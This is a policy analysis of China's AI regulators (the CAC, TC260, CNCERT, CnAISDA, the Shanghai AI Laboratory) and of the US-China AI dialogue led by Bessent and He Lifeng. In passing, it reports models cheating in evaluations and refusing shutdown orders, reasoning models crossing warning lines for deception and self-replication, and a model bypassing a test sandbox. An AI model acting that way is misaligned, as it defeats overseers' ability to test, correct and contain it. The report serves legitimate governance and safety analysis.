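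Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied Chinese energy decisions, such as those on offshore oil and the Three Gorges Dam, in *Policy Making in China* (1988). They found that ministries and provinces had to bargain with one another because they often had equal rank, and a body could not give binding orders to another of the same rank. A large project therefore needed the consent of many bodies, each with its own budget, information and goals. If one held out, the others had to offer it something or take the dispute to a leader who outranked them all. Leaders had little time for such disputes and depended on the same ministries for their facts. Scholars use the term "fragmented authoritarianism" for this pattern, in which a few leaders have the final say but the officials below them have to bargain.

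Andrew Mertha revised this account in 2009, arguing that journalists, activists and local officials had learned to join the bargaining, for instance over hydropower dams. Xi then strengthened the top leadership, and in 2018 the Party turned several of its informal leading groups into permanent commissions. In 2019, Wen-Hsuan Tsai and Wang Zhou called the result "integrated fragmentation", because the Party's groups coordinate the ministries without removing their separate interests.

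Authority over AI policy may even have become more divided. Asia Society sees more division since the 2022 Party congress because Xi has spread the field among several senior leaders instead of giving it to one. Cai Qi oversees the internet regulators, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and economic planning, Zhang Guoqing oversees industry, and He Lifeng oversees finance and the trade talks with the United States. This division can coexist with stronger control from the top, since Xi can settle any dispute that reaches him. But a rule on testing models for hacking skill would first have to pass through several of these portfolios.

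Outsiders have inferred much of this because Chinese ministries do not publish their disputes. Sheehan calls parts of his map informed speculation. The strongest evidence is which bodies sign a regulation and in what order.

### The CAC's review before release

In 2023 the CAC and six other bodies issued interim rules on generative AI. The rules require a review of any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots.

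A developer first tests its own model or pays an outside assessor to test it. It then gives the CAC's provincial office a report on the results, details of its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials there check the documents and try out the model. If they find no fault, they pass the file to the CAC in Beijing, which can run more tests and ask for changes. The service can open to the public once the CAC has registered it. A company that only builds an app on another company's registered model follows a shorter procedure with the local office. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services. Asia Society describes registration as the main way for generative AI services to get clearance, although the official term, "filing", suggests that the company merely notifies the regulator.

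The tests follow the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025. The standard developed from a February 2024 technical document that lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

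The 2024 document requires a developer to have at least 2,000 test questions. When assessors sample 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those that the assessors try. Another 500 questions, many about Chinese politics, history and culture, test whether the model refuses too often, and it may refuse no more than 5%. Without this limit, a developer could pass with a model that refused to discuss China.

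None of the 31 risks concerns a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. An early draft mentioned biological weapons and deception by AI as long-term risks (Elmgren and Guest 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*), but the first draft of the national standard left such risks out. A model could pass these tests and still have the abilities that CAISI and the NNSA look for.

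The rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a frontier model and use it internally without filing anything. This exemption would be a major problem for agreement C, which limits training, and would have little effect on agreement B, which requires tests before release.

According to Sheehan, the CAC has widened its attention over about two years to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the behaviour of agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry (MIIT) issued a policy on agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that developers are to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. Chinese officials have begun drafting a mandatory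 national standard for agent safety. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

American testers would recognise these concerns, but it is not publicly known whether CAC officials test for such behaviour before they register a service. Anthropic advocates placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which China has not proposed. Chinese standards do let developers commission third-party safety assessments, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report published by Prothom Alo.

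The CAC has unusually good access to the leadership, so a warning from it could reach the top quickly. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, also runs the office of Cai Qi's cyberspace commission and is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. These posts also tie the agency to ideology, and Sheehan believes it has little experience discussing technical or regulatory matters with foreign officials.

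### Who writes the standards and handles emergencies

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, turns the CAC's aims into tests. It belongs to the national standards system, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts it among the organisations under the CAC. Most of its standards are formally voluntary, but developers follow the one on generative AI because the CAC's reviewers follow it. The committee's new working group on AI safety and security (WG9) is leading many of the new standards. Sheehan expects WG9 to become important in how Chinese officials understand frontier risks, but it is too new to tell whether it will.

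CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, also works under the CAC. It collects reports of cyberattacks, warns network operators and deals with similar centres abroad, so it resembles CISA more than CAISI. Since November 2025, CAC rules have given network operators four hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. The American rules that Congress asked CISA to write allow 72 hours.

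The short deadlines would suit agreement A, the duty to warn. But the rules concern harm to networks and data, so a developer may not have to report that a model showed a dangerous ability in a test. In September 2025 TC260 also published a guide to AI emergencies. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* describes it as a framework for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. An incident channel needs such definitions, and Chinese officials could take them from the guide without waiting for a law.

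TC260 and CNCERT also published the AI Safety Governance Framework, China's nearest thing to an official list of frontier risks. Jiang (2025), in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*, reports that research institutes and companies helped develop version 2.0, which appeared on 15 September 2025. The first version, published a year earlier, had already said that a future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control a principle of governance, according to Prothom Alo. It also covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* says the main changes include a finer classification of risks, as well as principles for grading them.

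China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, called the new principle a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Its practical effect is smaller, because the Framework only makes recommendations. The Framework affects developers through the standards that TC260 bases on it, and Sheehan describes its list of risks as the roadmap for batches of these standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates let the CAC keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules.

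Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the China Academy of Cyberspace Research and a CAC technical centre among the drafters. Version 3.0 treats agents and robots as separate categories of risk, according to OhmyNews' Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. The framework recommends giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and having a human approve risky actions. It also discusses models that cheated in evaluations and refused orders to shut down. A US negotiator could probably accept all of that as a basis for talks, but version 3.0 also counts supply cut-offs caused by some countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI.

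### Industry, science, planning and trade

MIIT co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. Its institute CAICT has assessed AI products as a third party since 2018. CAICT's Fangsheng platform scores models' answers for gender bias, violence and "public order and morality". Elmgren and Guest noticed that the platform also checked for "anti-human inclinations" and for demands by a model for rights, which might indicate concern about loss of control. CAICT tests many models, largely because a good score helps companies sell their products, but a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to take part.

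CAICT also manages an industry alliance through which 17 developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. CAICT does not put extreme risks first, and one of its reports, described in *AI Safety in China #24*, gives loss of control a "medium-low priority" because the harm would be very severe but is unlikely in the near term. In July 2026 Chinese authorities were building a new safety benchmark for models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, mentions data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as its concerns, and these are problems of ordinary products more than of frontier models.

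The science ministry, MOST, changed its role in 2023, when the Party revived its Central Science and Technology Commission, now under Ding Xuexiang, and made MOST the commission's office. People at the ministry have told Sheehan that it is supposed to be "the OSTP of China", a reference to the White House science office. MOST advises the leadership on where AI is heading and funds large research projects, but it has stepped back from domestic regulation. For example, MOST led the early push for ethics reviews of sensitive research, but MIIT took the lead when those reviews became a regulation in 2025.

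The NDRC's role is the hardest to establish. According to Sheehan, top leaders apparently gave it the job of coordinating AI policy across the ministries after ChatGPT appeared, but never announced this. He has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group for this purpose, but could not confirm it. There is some indirect evidence for the coordinating role, since the NDRC has been the second signatory of important AI regulations since mid-2023 and leads "AI+", the State Council's plan to spread AI through the economy.

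The NDRC has also started to speak publicly about AI law. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its department for innovation and high technology, said that China would speed up legislation on AI. The rules are to cover AI from development to use, and Wang stressed that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, a report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. The announcement fits the NDRC's coordinating role, but it doesn't show that the NDRC can overrule the CAC or MIIT. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

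At the same event, Wang called for countries to work together on vulnerability notices, risk warnings and incident response, as Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reported. This is close to the content of agreement A. But the NDRC's strengths are investment and computing infrastructure, and it would need other bodies to tell it what had happened in an incident.

The NDRC also oversees the National Data Administration, which took over part of the CAC's work on data in 2023. In November 2026, the administration published draft rules that would require AI companies to set up emergency procedures and prevent outputs that endanger national security, according to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026). Developers would then have to satisfy another body on a subject the CAC already regulates.

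The Commerce Ministry gained a more direct power in October 2026, when it and MOST proposed new export controls. The draft covers 40 technologies, many of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ministry opened the draft to comments for a month but required companies to start registering such exports immediately.

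*CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, by the analyst Colville, sets out the draft's unusually concrete thresholds. A company would need a licence to export a model that has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or ranks in the top ten of a leaderboard. The draft would ban the export of systems with high success rates at running malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying themselves.

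Somebody would have to measure those abilities to apply that ban, so the draft could give a Chinese body a mandate to test frontier models, which none has now. The mandate would cover only models going abroad. The draft could also affect more releases than an American export control does, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, including foreigners. It is not yet clear whether publication would count as export, and Colville asks whether the licences will amount to more than extra paperwork. Like the US controls on Anthropic's models in June, the draft would still let developers train and use models at home.

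### Police, state security and the military

The Ministry of Public Security, China's national police, enforces network security and investigates cybercrime. Its Cybersecurity Protection Bureau runs a graded system that requires companies to give stricter protection to networks whose failure would cause more damage. A 2018 regulation lets police inspect internet companies and data centres on site. Agreement C would require similar visits to count chips and examine training records. The police have useful experience of gaining access to such sites, but they would need outside experts to understand what they found.

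The Ministry of State Security is China's foreign intelligence service and also works against spies at home. Sheehan lists it as taking part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities, which makes it the closest Chinese match for the NSA. Public sources do not make clear whether it tests frontier models themselves. Its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had raised the danger to China's critical infrastructure. He listed six risks from AI, with political security first, and called for a platform to supervise AI safety, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. His article shows that the security services want a say in AI policy, but it leaves open who would run the platform.

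The People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, not to the State Council. The commission's science and technology arm has groups in cities such as Shenzhen that look for commercial advances with military uses, so the army can follow frontier AI and report on it to China's top leaders without going through a civilian ministry. The CAC's filing rules concern public services and give it no access to military systems. A promise that the CAC carried out would probably not cover those systems.

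### CnAISDA and the institutes that run tests

When Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in 2023, Chinese experts began to press for one too. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts also told the Chinese side that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation to the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, which the Biden administration was about to host. Parts of the bureaucracy competed to control the new body. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes rival institutions in Beijing and Shanghai and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

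The outcome, CnAISDA, appeared in Paris in February 2025. Its Chinese name uses the word "network", not "association". Singer and colleagues explain the design as a way for the government to avoid choosing a winner. Their explanation is again an outside interpretation, though it is based on dozens of interviews. Lieberthal and Oksenberg would have found it familiar, since a coalition let each competitor keep its standing and spared a leader from ruling between them.

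CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, and CCID, a research centre under MIIT. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has been its main public voice.

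The network's relation to the government remains unclear. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that an NDRC official has confirmed the government backs it, and people have told Sheehan that it sits under the NDRC. In October 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget. It gives foreign institutes a point of contact but tests no models itself. Its members do whatever testing there is.

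CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI all evaluate models. BAAI's FlagEval platform includes some safety tests. Of the three, the Shanghai laboratory has done the most on extreme risks. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks and used it to assess Chinese and foreign models. The evaluation, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covers seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. The evaluators set a yellow line for each danger as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. They ran some of the tests with Inspect, software from Britain's AI safety institute.

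No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception, and most models crossed it for manipulation. The evaluators could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons.

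These results cover models from mid-2025 and are weak evidence about the present frontier. Prothom Alo reports that in 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox in which the British institute was testing it. The laboratory's evaluation is better evidence about the testers. They studied roughly what American and British institutes study, with some of the same tools, and could compare notes with them. Elmgren and colleagues still consider China's safety research and testing far less mature than America's. The laboratory could only publish its findings, and would have had no power to delay a model's release if the model had crossed a red line.

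### How the Chinese gap differs from the American one

The Chinese institutes do not appear to have ties to developers as close as CAISI's. According to Asia Society, they also seem to lack comparable ties to cyber and biological security experts or to the police. Such ties would let them test models under classified conditions. China is therefore weaker than the United States at testing models, but it has more control over their release.

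This suggests that China could close part of the gap without a new law. TC260 could add tests of dangerous abilities to the filing standard, the CAC could require developers to pass them, and CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory could run them. A similar step in the United States would probably need an act of Congress. A Chinese developer would also be much less likely than Anthropic's customer to go to court over such a requirement.

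One weakness of this idea is that the CAC would have to judge results its staff are not trained to assess. Another is that ministries with an interest in growth would have a say in how strict the tests became. Filing would also still miss models that companies keep for their own use. The new legislation could change this, since the NDRC wants it to cover development as well, but no text is public. The revision of existing cyber law discussed in *AI Safety in China #23* creates no new binding duties for developers.

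The table lists what each body can do now for the seven tasks. A dash means the body has no evident role. Entries on coordination, state security and the military are based largely on outside analysis.

| Body | Negotiate and interpret | Test models | Collect information | Issue binding orders and penalties | Receive inspectors or evidence; check the other side | Send and receive alerts | Decide on a breach and respond |
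|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top leaders and Party commissions | Approve China's position | – | Reports from ministries | Can direct all bodies below | Would have to approve inspections | Would receive the gravest warnings | Final decision |
| CAC | Regulatory advice | Yes, mainly for political content | Filing documents; cyber incident reports | Can refuse or suspend a public service | – | Through CNCERT | Penalties on Chinese services |
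| TC260 | Defines risks and terms | Writes test standards | – | No; the CAC applies its standards | – | Guide to grading AI incidents | – |
| CNCERT | – | – | Cyber incident reports | No | – | Cyber warnings, also with foreign centres | Technical evidence |
| MIIT and CAICT | Technical advice | CAICT, if developers take part | Test results; industry data | Co-signs AI rules | – | – | – |
| MOST | Scientific advice | – | Research projects | Joint author of draft export controls | – | – | – |
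| NDRC | Reported to coordinate ministries | – | Computing infrastructure | Co-signs AI rules; leads on new legislation | – | Has called for shared warnings | – |
| Commerce Ministry | Trade matters | – | Register of AI exports | Export controls, partly still in draft | – | – | Export restrictions |
| Public Security | – | – | Network inspections | Network security and criminal law | Can enter data centres | Cybercrime reports | Investigations |
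| State Security | Security advice | Cyber vulnerabilities; models unclear | Foreign intelligence | State security cases | Foreign intelligence | Could detect an attack | Evidence |
| Military | Military matters | Not public | Follows commercial advances | Within the military | Military intelligence | Could detect an attack | Military advice |
| Foreign Ministry | Speaks for China on AI governance | – | – | No | – | Diplomatic messages | Diplomatic protests |
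| CnAISDA | Contact with foreign institutes | No, only its members do | – | No | – | No formal duty | – |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI | Technical advice | Yes, including some extreme risks | What developers offer or publish | No | Can test published foreign models | No formal duty | Technical advice |

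## Who has spoken for each government in the talks so far?

The United States and China have held at least two rounds of official talks on AI, under two American presidents. Diplomats and White House staff led the round in Geneva in May 2024. By September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who had been negotiating tariffs with each other for more than a year, had taken over the talks. The published accounts of these rounds do not mention anyone from CAISI, the NNSA or the Chinese institutes that test models.

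### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that experts from their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House (2024), the leaders of the American team were Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. The other members came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

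Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China. The ministry's account, which Geopolitechs (2024) translated, also lists officials from MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the office of the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. China brought its main AI regulator and the three other civilian bodies that do most to shape its AI policy. The account lists nobody from the police, state security or the military.

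The White House listed nobody from the Energy Department, the Pentagon or CISA. The Commerce Department did attend, but neither government said whether its people came from the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, or from BIS, the export-control bureau. The difference would have mattered to the Chinese side, which used the meeting to protest against American technology restrictions.

The Americans complained in turn about the misuse of AI, including by China. Geopolitechs saw very limited consensus and no material outcome, and the two governments never held a second session. Sheehan thinks the Foreign Ministry's arms control department would be a better choice than Yang's to lead such talks, because the arms control department coordinates the ministry's work on AI.

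Presidents Biden and Xi reached a more precise result when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. Both governments wrote afterwards that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the two countries should develop military AI prudently. The United States had already adopted the nuclear rule for itself in 2022, so the new element was China's agreement. Neither government named an agency to carry out the statement or proposed a way to check compliance. But each president could keep the promise by giving orders to his own armed forces, without needing anything from a company or a regulator.

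### How the Treasury came to lead

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in mid-May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and two new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. It was a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who told reporters on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The article does not name the bodies that would take part.

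Finance officials had reportedly prepared the agreement. Sheehan identifies the vice finance minister who discussed the dialogue with Bessent before the summit as Liao Min. The two men already knew each other's positions from the 2025 tariff conflict. After the first truce, in May 2025, the White House's *Fact Sheet* listed Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, as the US representatives for further talks and He Lifeng as China's. Liao was on He's team at the talks in Kuala Lumpur that October. By then the negotiators were also discussing TikTok, fentanyl, rare earths and the relationship as a whole, according to NDTV Profit's *US, China Reach Framework For Trump-Xi Meeting*.

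Bessent therefore had a working channel to Beijing that he could use for another subject, which probably explains his role better than the Treasury's knowledge of AI does. Neither government has publicly explained why he was chosen. Bessent said in November that he had set up the dialogue "at President Trump's direction", according to Sputnik, and China's Commerce Ministry treats the dialogue as part of the trade consultations.

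The Treasury already had some involvement in AI policy by September, because the executive order of June 2026 had given it a role in setting up the voluntary testing framework. But CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, which is led by Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China while Bessent has been more hawkish, and Trump has acknowledged both positions, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). Bessent would probably need help from Lutnick's department to carry out a deal on testing or information from developers.

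### New York and Washington, September 2026

In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the two sides planned to discuss AI before Xi's state visit. They held these discussions during trade consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names He, Bessent and Greer at the first day's meeting and mentions AI in one sentence. AI specialists may have accompanied them, but the report names no aides from either side. China's Commerce Ministry later counted these exchanges as the first session of the AI dialogue, according to Global Times.

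Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel. American officials announced the plan before the presidents met. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet with one sentence on the channel and two on the dialogue.

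The presidents' own part is harder to judge. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about superintelligence at length, but also that they had not spent much time on it. He added that China wanted to stop American progress.

CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. This work is separate from the AI channel. If an AI agent broke into a military network, both channels could be relevant, and it is not publicly known which the governments would use first.

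### Two texts for one agreement

Each government published its own text. The table compares the two texts and includes what officials on each side said in the following weeks about the dialogue.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Stated purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
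| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026"; the Commerce Ministry said before the end of November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Topics officials added | Testing before release; human judgement; agents out of control; weapons abilities reaching non-state actors | A central role for the United Nations in AI governance |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's response did not go that far. A Chinese spokesperson quoted by Al Bayan said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the wording the United States had chosen. This polite reply does not commit China to using the term, and Chinese officials kept writing "AI".

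The deadlines also differ slightly. The American wording, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), could mean that the exchange had to happen before November began, but the newspaper took it to refer to the presidents' planned meeting that month.

The two governments' differences over the agenda matter more. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent listed both "keeping human judgment firmly in command" and the exchange on testing as subjects in his speech in New York on 10 November. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that he has also suggested discussing how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody can control and how to keep non-state actors from gaining cyber and biological weapons abilities. EconoTimes'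 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list testing or human authority as areas of work.

China has not rejected these topics, and some of its agencies already work on them. But so far only the United States has announced that the dialogue will cover testing, and China has not said it will send anyone who could discuss testing.

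The two texts agree closely on the incident channel because both describe it so briefly. The governments "agreed to establish" it, and neither has said publicly that it is working. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents each side would have to report, or what should happen after an alert. The consultant Paul Triolo suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that it would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Neither government is known to have adopted this outside proposal.

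Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued in a panel discussion covered by the same report that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Rivalry could well explain why the two sides avoided a detailed agenda. It explains less well why details of the channel are missing, because neither country would lose a technological advantage by naming an office to answer the other's calls.

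### Who answers for China

He Lifeng is the only Chinese lead confirmed in an official text, the Commerce Ministry's September statement. After the Beijing summit, Sheehan had expected him to lead because he was already Bessent's usual counterpart.

It is still unclear which ministry works under He on AI. Sheehan thought the NDRC would be a logical choice to lead the delegation because of its reported role in coordinating AI policy. It also has close ties to He, who was a vice-chair and then the chair between 2014 and 2022. His protégé, Zheng Shanjie, now runs the commission. But neither the official summary of the September consultations nor Xinhua's account of their first day mentions the NDRC.

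Sheehan expected the Foreign Ministry's arms control department to lead if the NDRC did not. The ministry has spoken publicly about the dialogue, and on 28 September its spokesman Guo called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance. But such comments do not show that the ministry negotiates, and no official text lists the arms control department as a participant in the 2026 talks.

The Finance Ministry's claim to a role in the talks rests on Liao Min's reported contacts with Bessent before the Beijing summit. Sheehan thought the ministry might keep a coordinating role because of this early involvement and because it is the Treasury's natural counterpart. No public statement since then has confirmed that it has one.

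China's Commerce Ministry announced the terms of the dialogue, so it may be doing the staff work, as it does for other parts of the trade talks, although nobody has confirmed this. Sheehan had mentioned the ministry only in connection with export controls. It does not test models or regulate AI services in China.

He Lifeng's rank partly makes up for this. As a vice premier and a member of the Politburo, he can take a proposal to the top leadership much faster than Yang Tao could in 2024. He also runs the office of the Party's economic commission, which Xi chairs. But the internet regulators answer to another leader, so if Bessent asked for a particular test of Chinese models, He Lifeng would need the agreement of colleagues who are not publicly part of the talks.

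In Geneva, by contrast, the CAC, MIIT and MOST attended. That delegation probably knew more about AI than the current one, which has better access to Xi. Sheehan has proposed combining these strengths by having the CAC lead a working group on testing within a larger delegation. The two governments have not announced any working groups for the AI dialogue.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during that year's APEC summit. Most public information about their discussion of AI comes from later statements by American officials.

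Bessent told CNBC, in the two wordings described earlier, that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The nearest Chinese equivalent is Xinhua's account of what Xi told Trump. In the version in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This sentence does not mention the military, and it is Xi's proposal, not something both sides had accepted.

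The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is therefore much weaker than for the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing. The Shenzhen understanding would also cover far more, since armed forces could use AI in many decisions unrelated to nuclear weapons. The official who described it heads a finance ministry, but the Pentagon and the Chinese military would have to apply it, and neither is known to have published its own version.

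The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced the next day in Washington have a similar weakness, because he did not put anyone in charge of negotiating them. The November announcement was a change of position. After the September summit, he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times. When he made the announcement, he was also replacing the White House's cyber director over a series of technology outages, WGCU reported, so one of the few White House offices with a role in testing AI models was getting a new director.

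### The November exchange and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 17 November EconoTimes noted that the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so both sides could count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. But the presidents had only an hour and also had trade, Iran and chips to discuss, so they could hardly have compared testing methods seriously. A working session may also have taken place without publicity.

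The new Board of Trade made more visible progress. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry said that the board's agricultural working group would meet soon (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The same trade teams had produced both the board and the AI dialogue, so they can evidently turn a summit promise into a body that meets. But farm goods and tariffs are their ordinary work, and ministries already have staff to handle them.

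The presidents are next expected to meet at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami in December 2026. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources as saying, as early as July, that Washington was treating the summit largely as a setting for that meeting. Trump and Xi could use it to name the offices responsible for the incident channel. The American side will probably not have settled its own position by then, because the Super Intelligence Force's report will not yet be due. The consultations led by Bessent and He depend on the current trade truce, which runs only until 10 January.

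## Does divided authority make an agreement harder to reach?

Several analysts blame the slow progress of the talks partly on the gap between expertise and authority, and their account of how divided agencies get in the way is plausible. But distrust between the two governments might also have led to an unstaffed incident channel and guardrails with no content, even if each government had one competent AI agency.

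### Counterparts that cannot easily work together

CAISI has no obvious Chinese counterpart, because CnAISDA is a network that does not test models itself. Asia Society expects this difference to complicate any attempt to name official technical partners. CAISI would probably have to deal with one of CnAISDA's members, but the United States has put trade restrictions on one that does run tests, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).

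The Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List in 2025. Anyone sending a listed organisation certain American goods, software or technology needs a licence from BIS. The listing does not forbid conversation or the sharing of published research, but to find out why two teams got different scores for the same model, testers have to compare unpublished questions, software and results. An American laboratory that sent such material to BAAI might need a licence, and its lawyers might advise against any contact. CAISI would also have to explain why it was meeting an institute that another part of its department treats as a security risk.

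The department has also listed the developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Yet Zhipu had signed the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, as *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes.

These restrictions are a real obstacle, but one the US government could remove fairly easily. American officials could approach other members of the network, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT, and BIS could exempt safety testing. Siddiqui and colleagues mention a precedent from the Biden years, when the government created exemptions that let American companies work with Chinese organisations on technical standards. Asia Society observed in June 2026 that American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers at international meetings. The Entity List doesn't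 explain this, because the export rules didn't stop officials from talking to researchers there.

### Negotiators who need other agencies' consent

Sheehan says the Chinese officials best placed to deal with Americans often have little power at home, and the powerful ones often lack the experience or the wish to deal with foreigners. Asia Society says the Foreign Ministry does not have the rank, budget or technical staff to direct the CAC, the NDRC or the military. The Commerce Ministry has more leverage through its export controls, but the NDRC and other higher-ranking bodies can take over a sensitive case.

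American officials thought they saw such a problem in October 2025. About three weeks before Trump and Xi were due to meet, China had announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons. A senior US official said a fight between agencies in Beijing was affecting the negotiations, according to The Irish Times' *Scott Bessent slams China* (2025). Bessent thought Xi might not have known about the announcement. If so, He Lifeng's team had been negotiating without control over the most important measure.

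The same article gives a reason to doubt this. US officials also said that Li Chenggang, He Lifeng's top trade negotiator, had threatened in August to "retaliate beyond all expectations". According to the Greek news site Reporter, China maintained that it had told Washington about the new licensing rules in advance. The negotiators therefore seem to have known roughly what was coming. Blaming quarrelling agencies may also have suited Bessent, because it let him criticise the controls without accusing Xi just before a summit.

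On the American side, Bessent has the president's backing, but Asia Society expects the Treasury's small staff to have trouble coordinating all the bodies that will want a place in the AI talks.

### Different mandates, different risks

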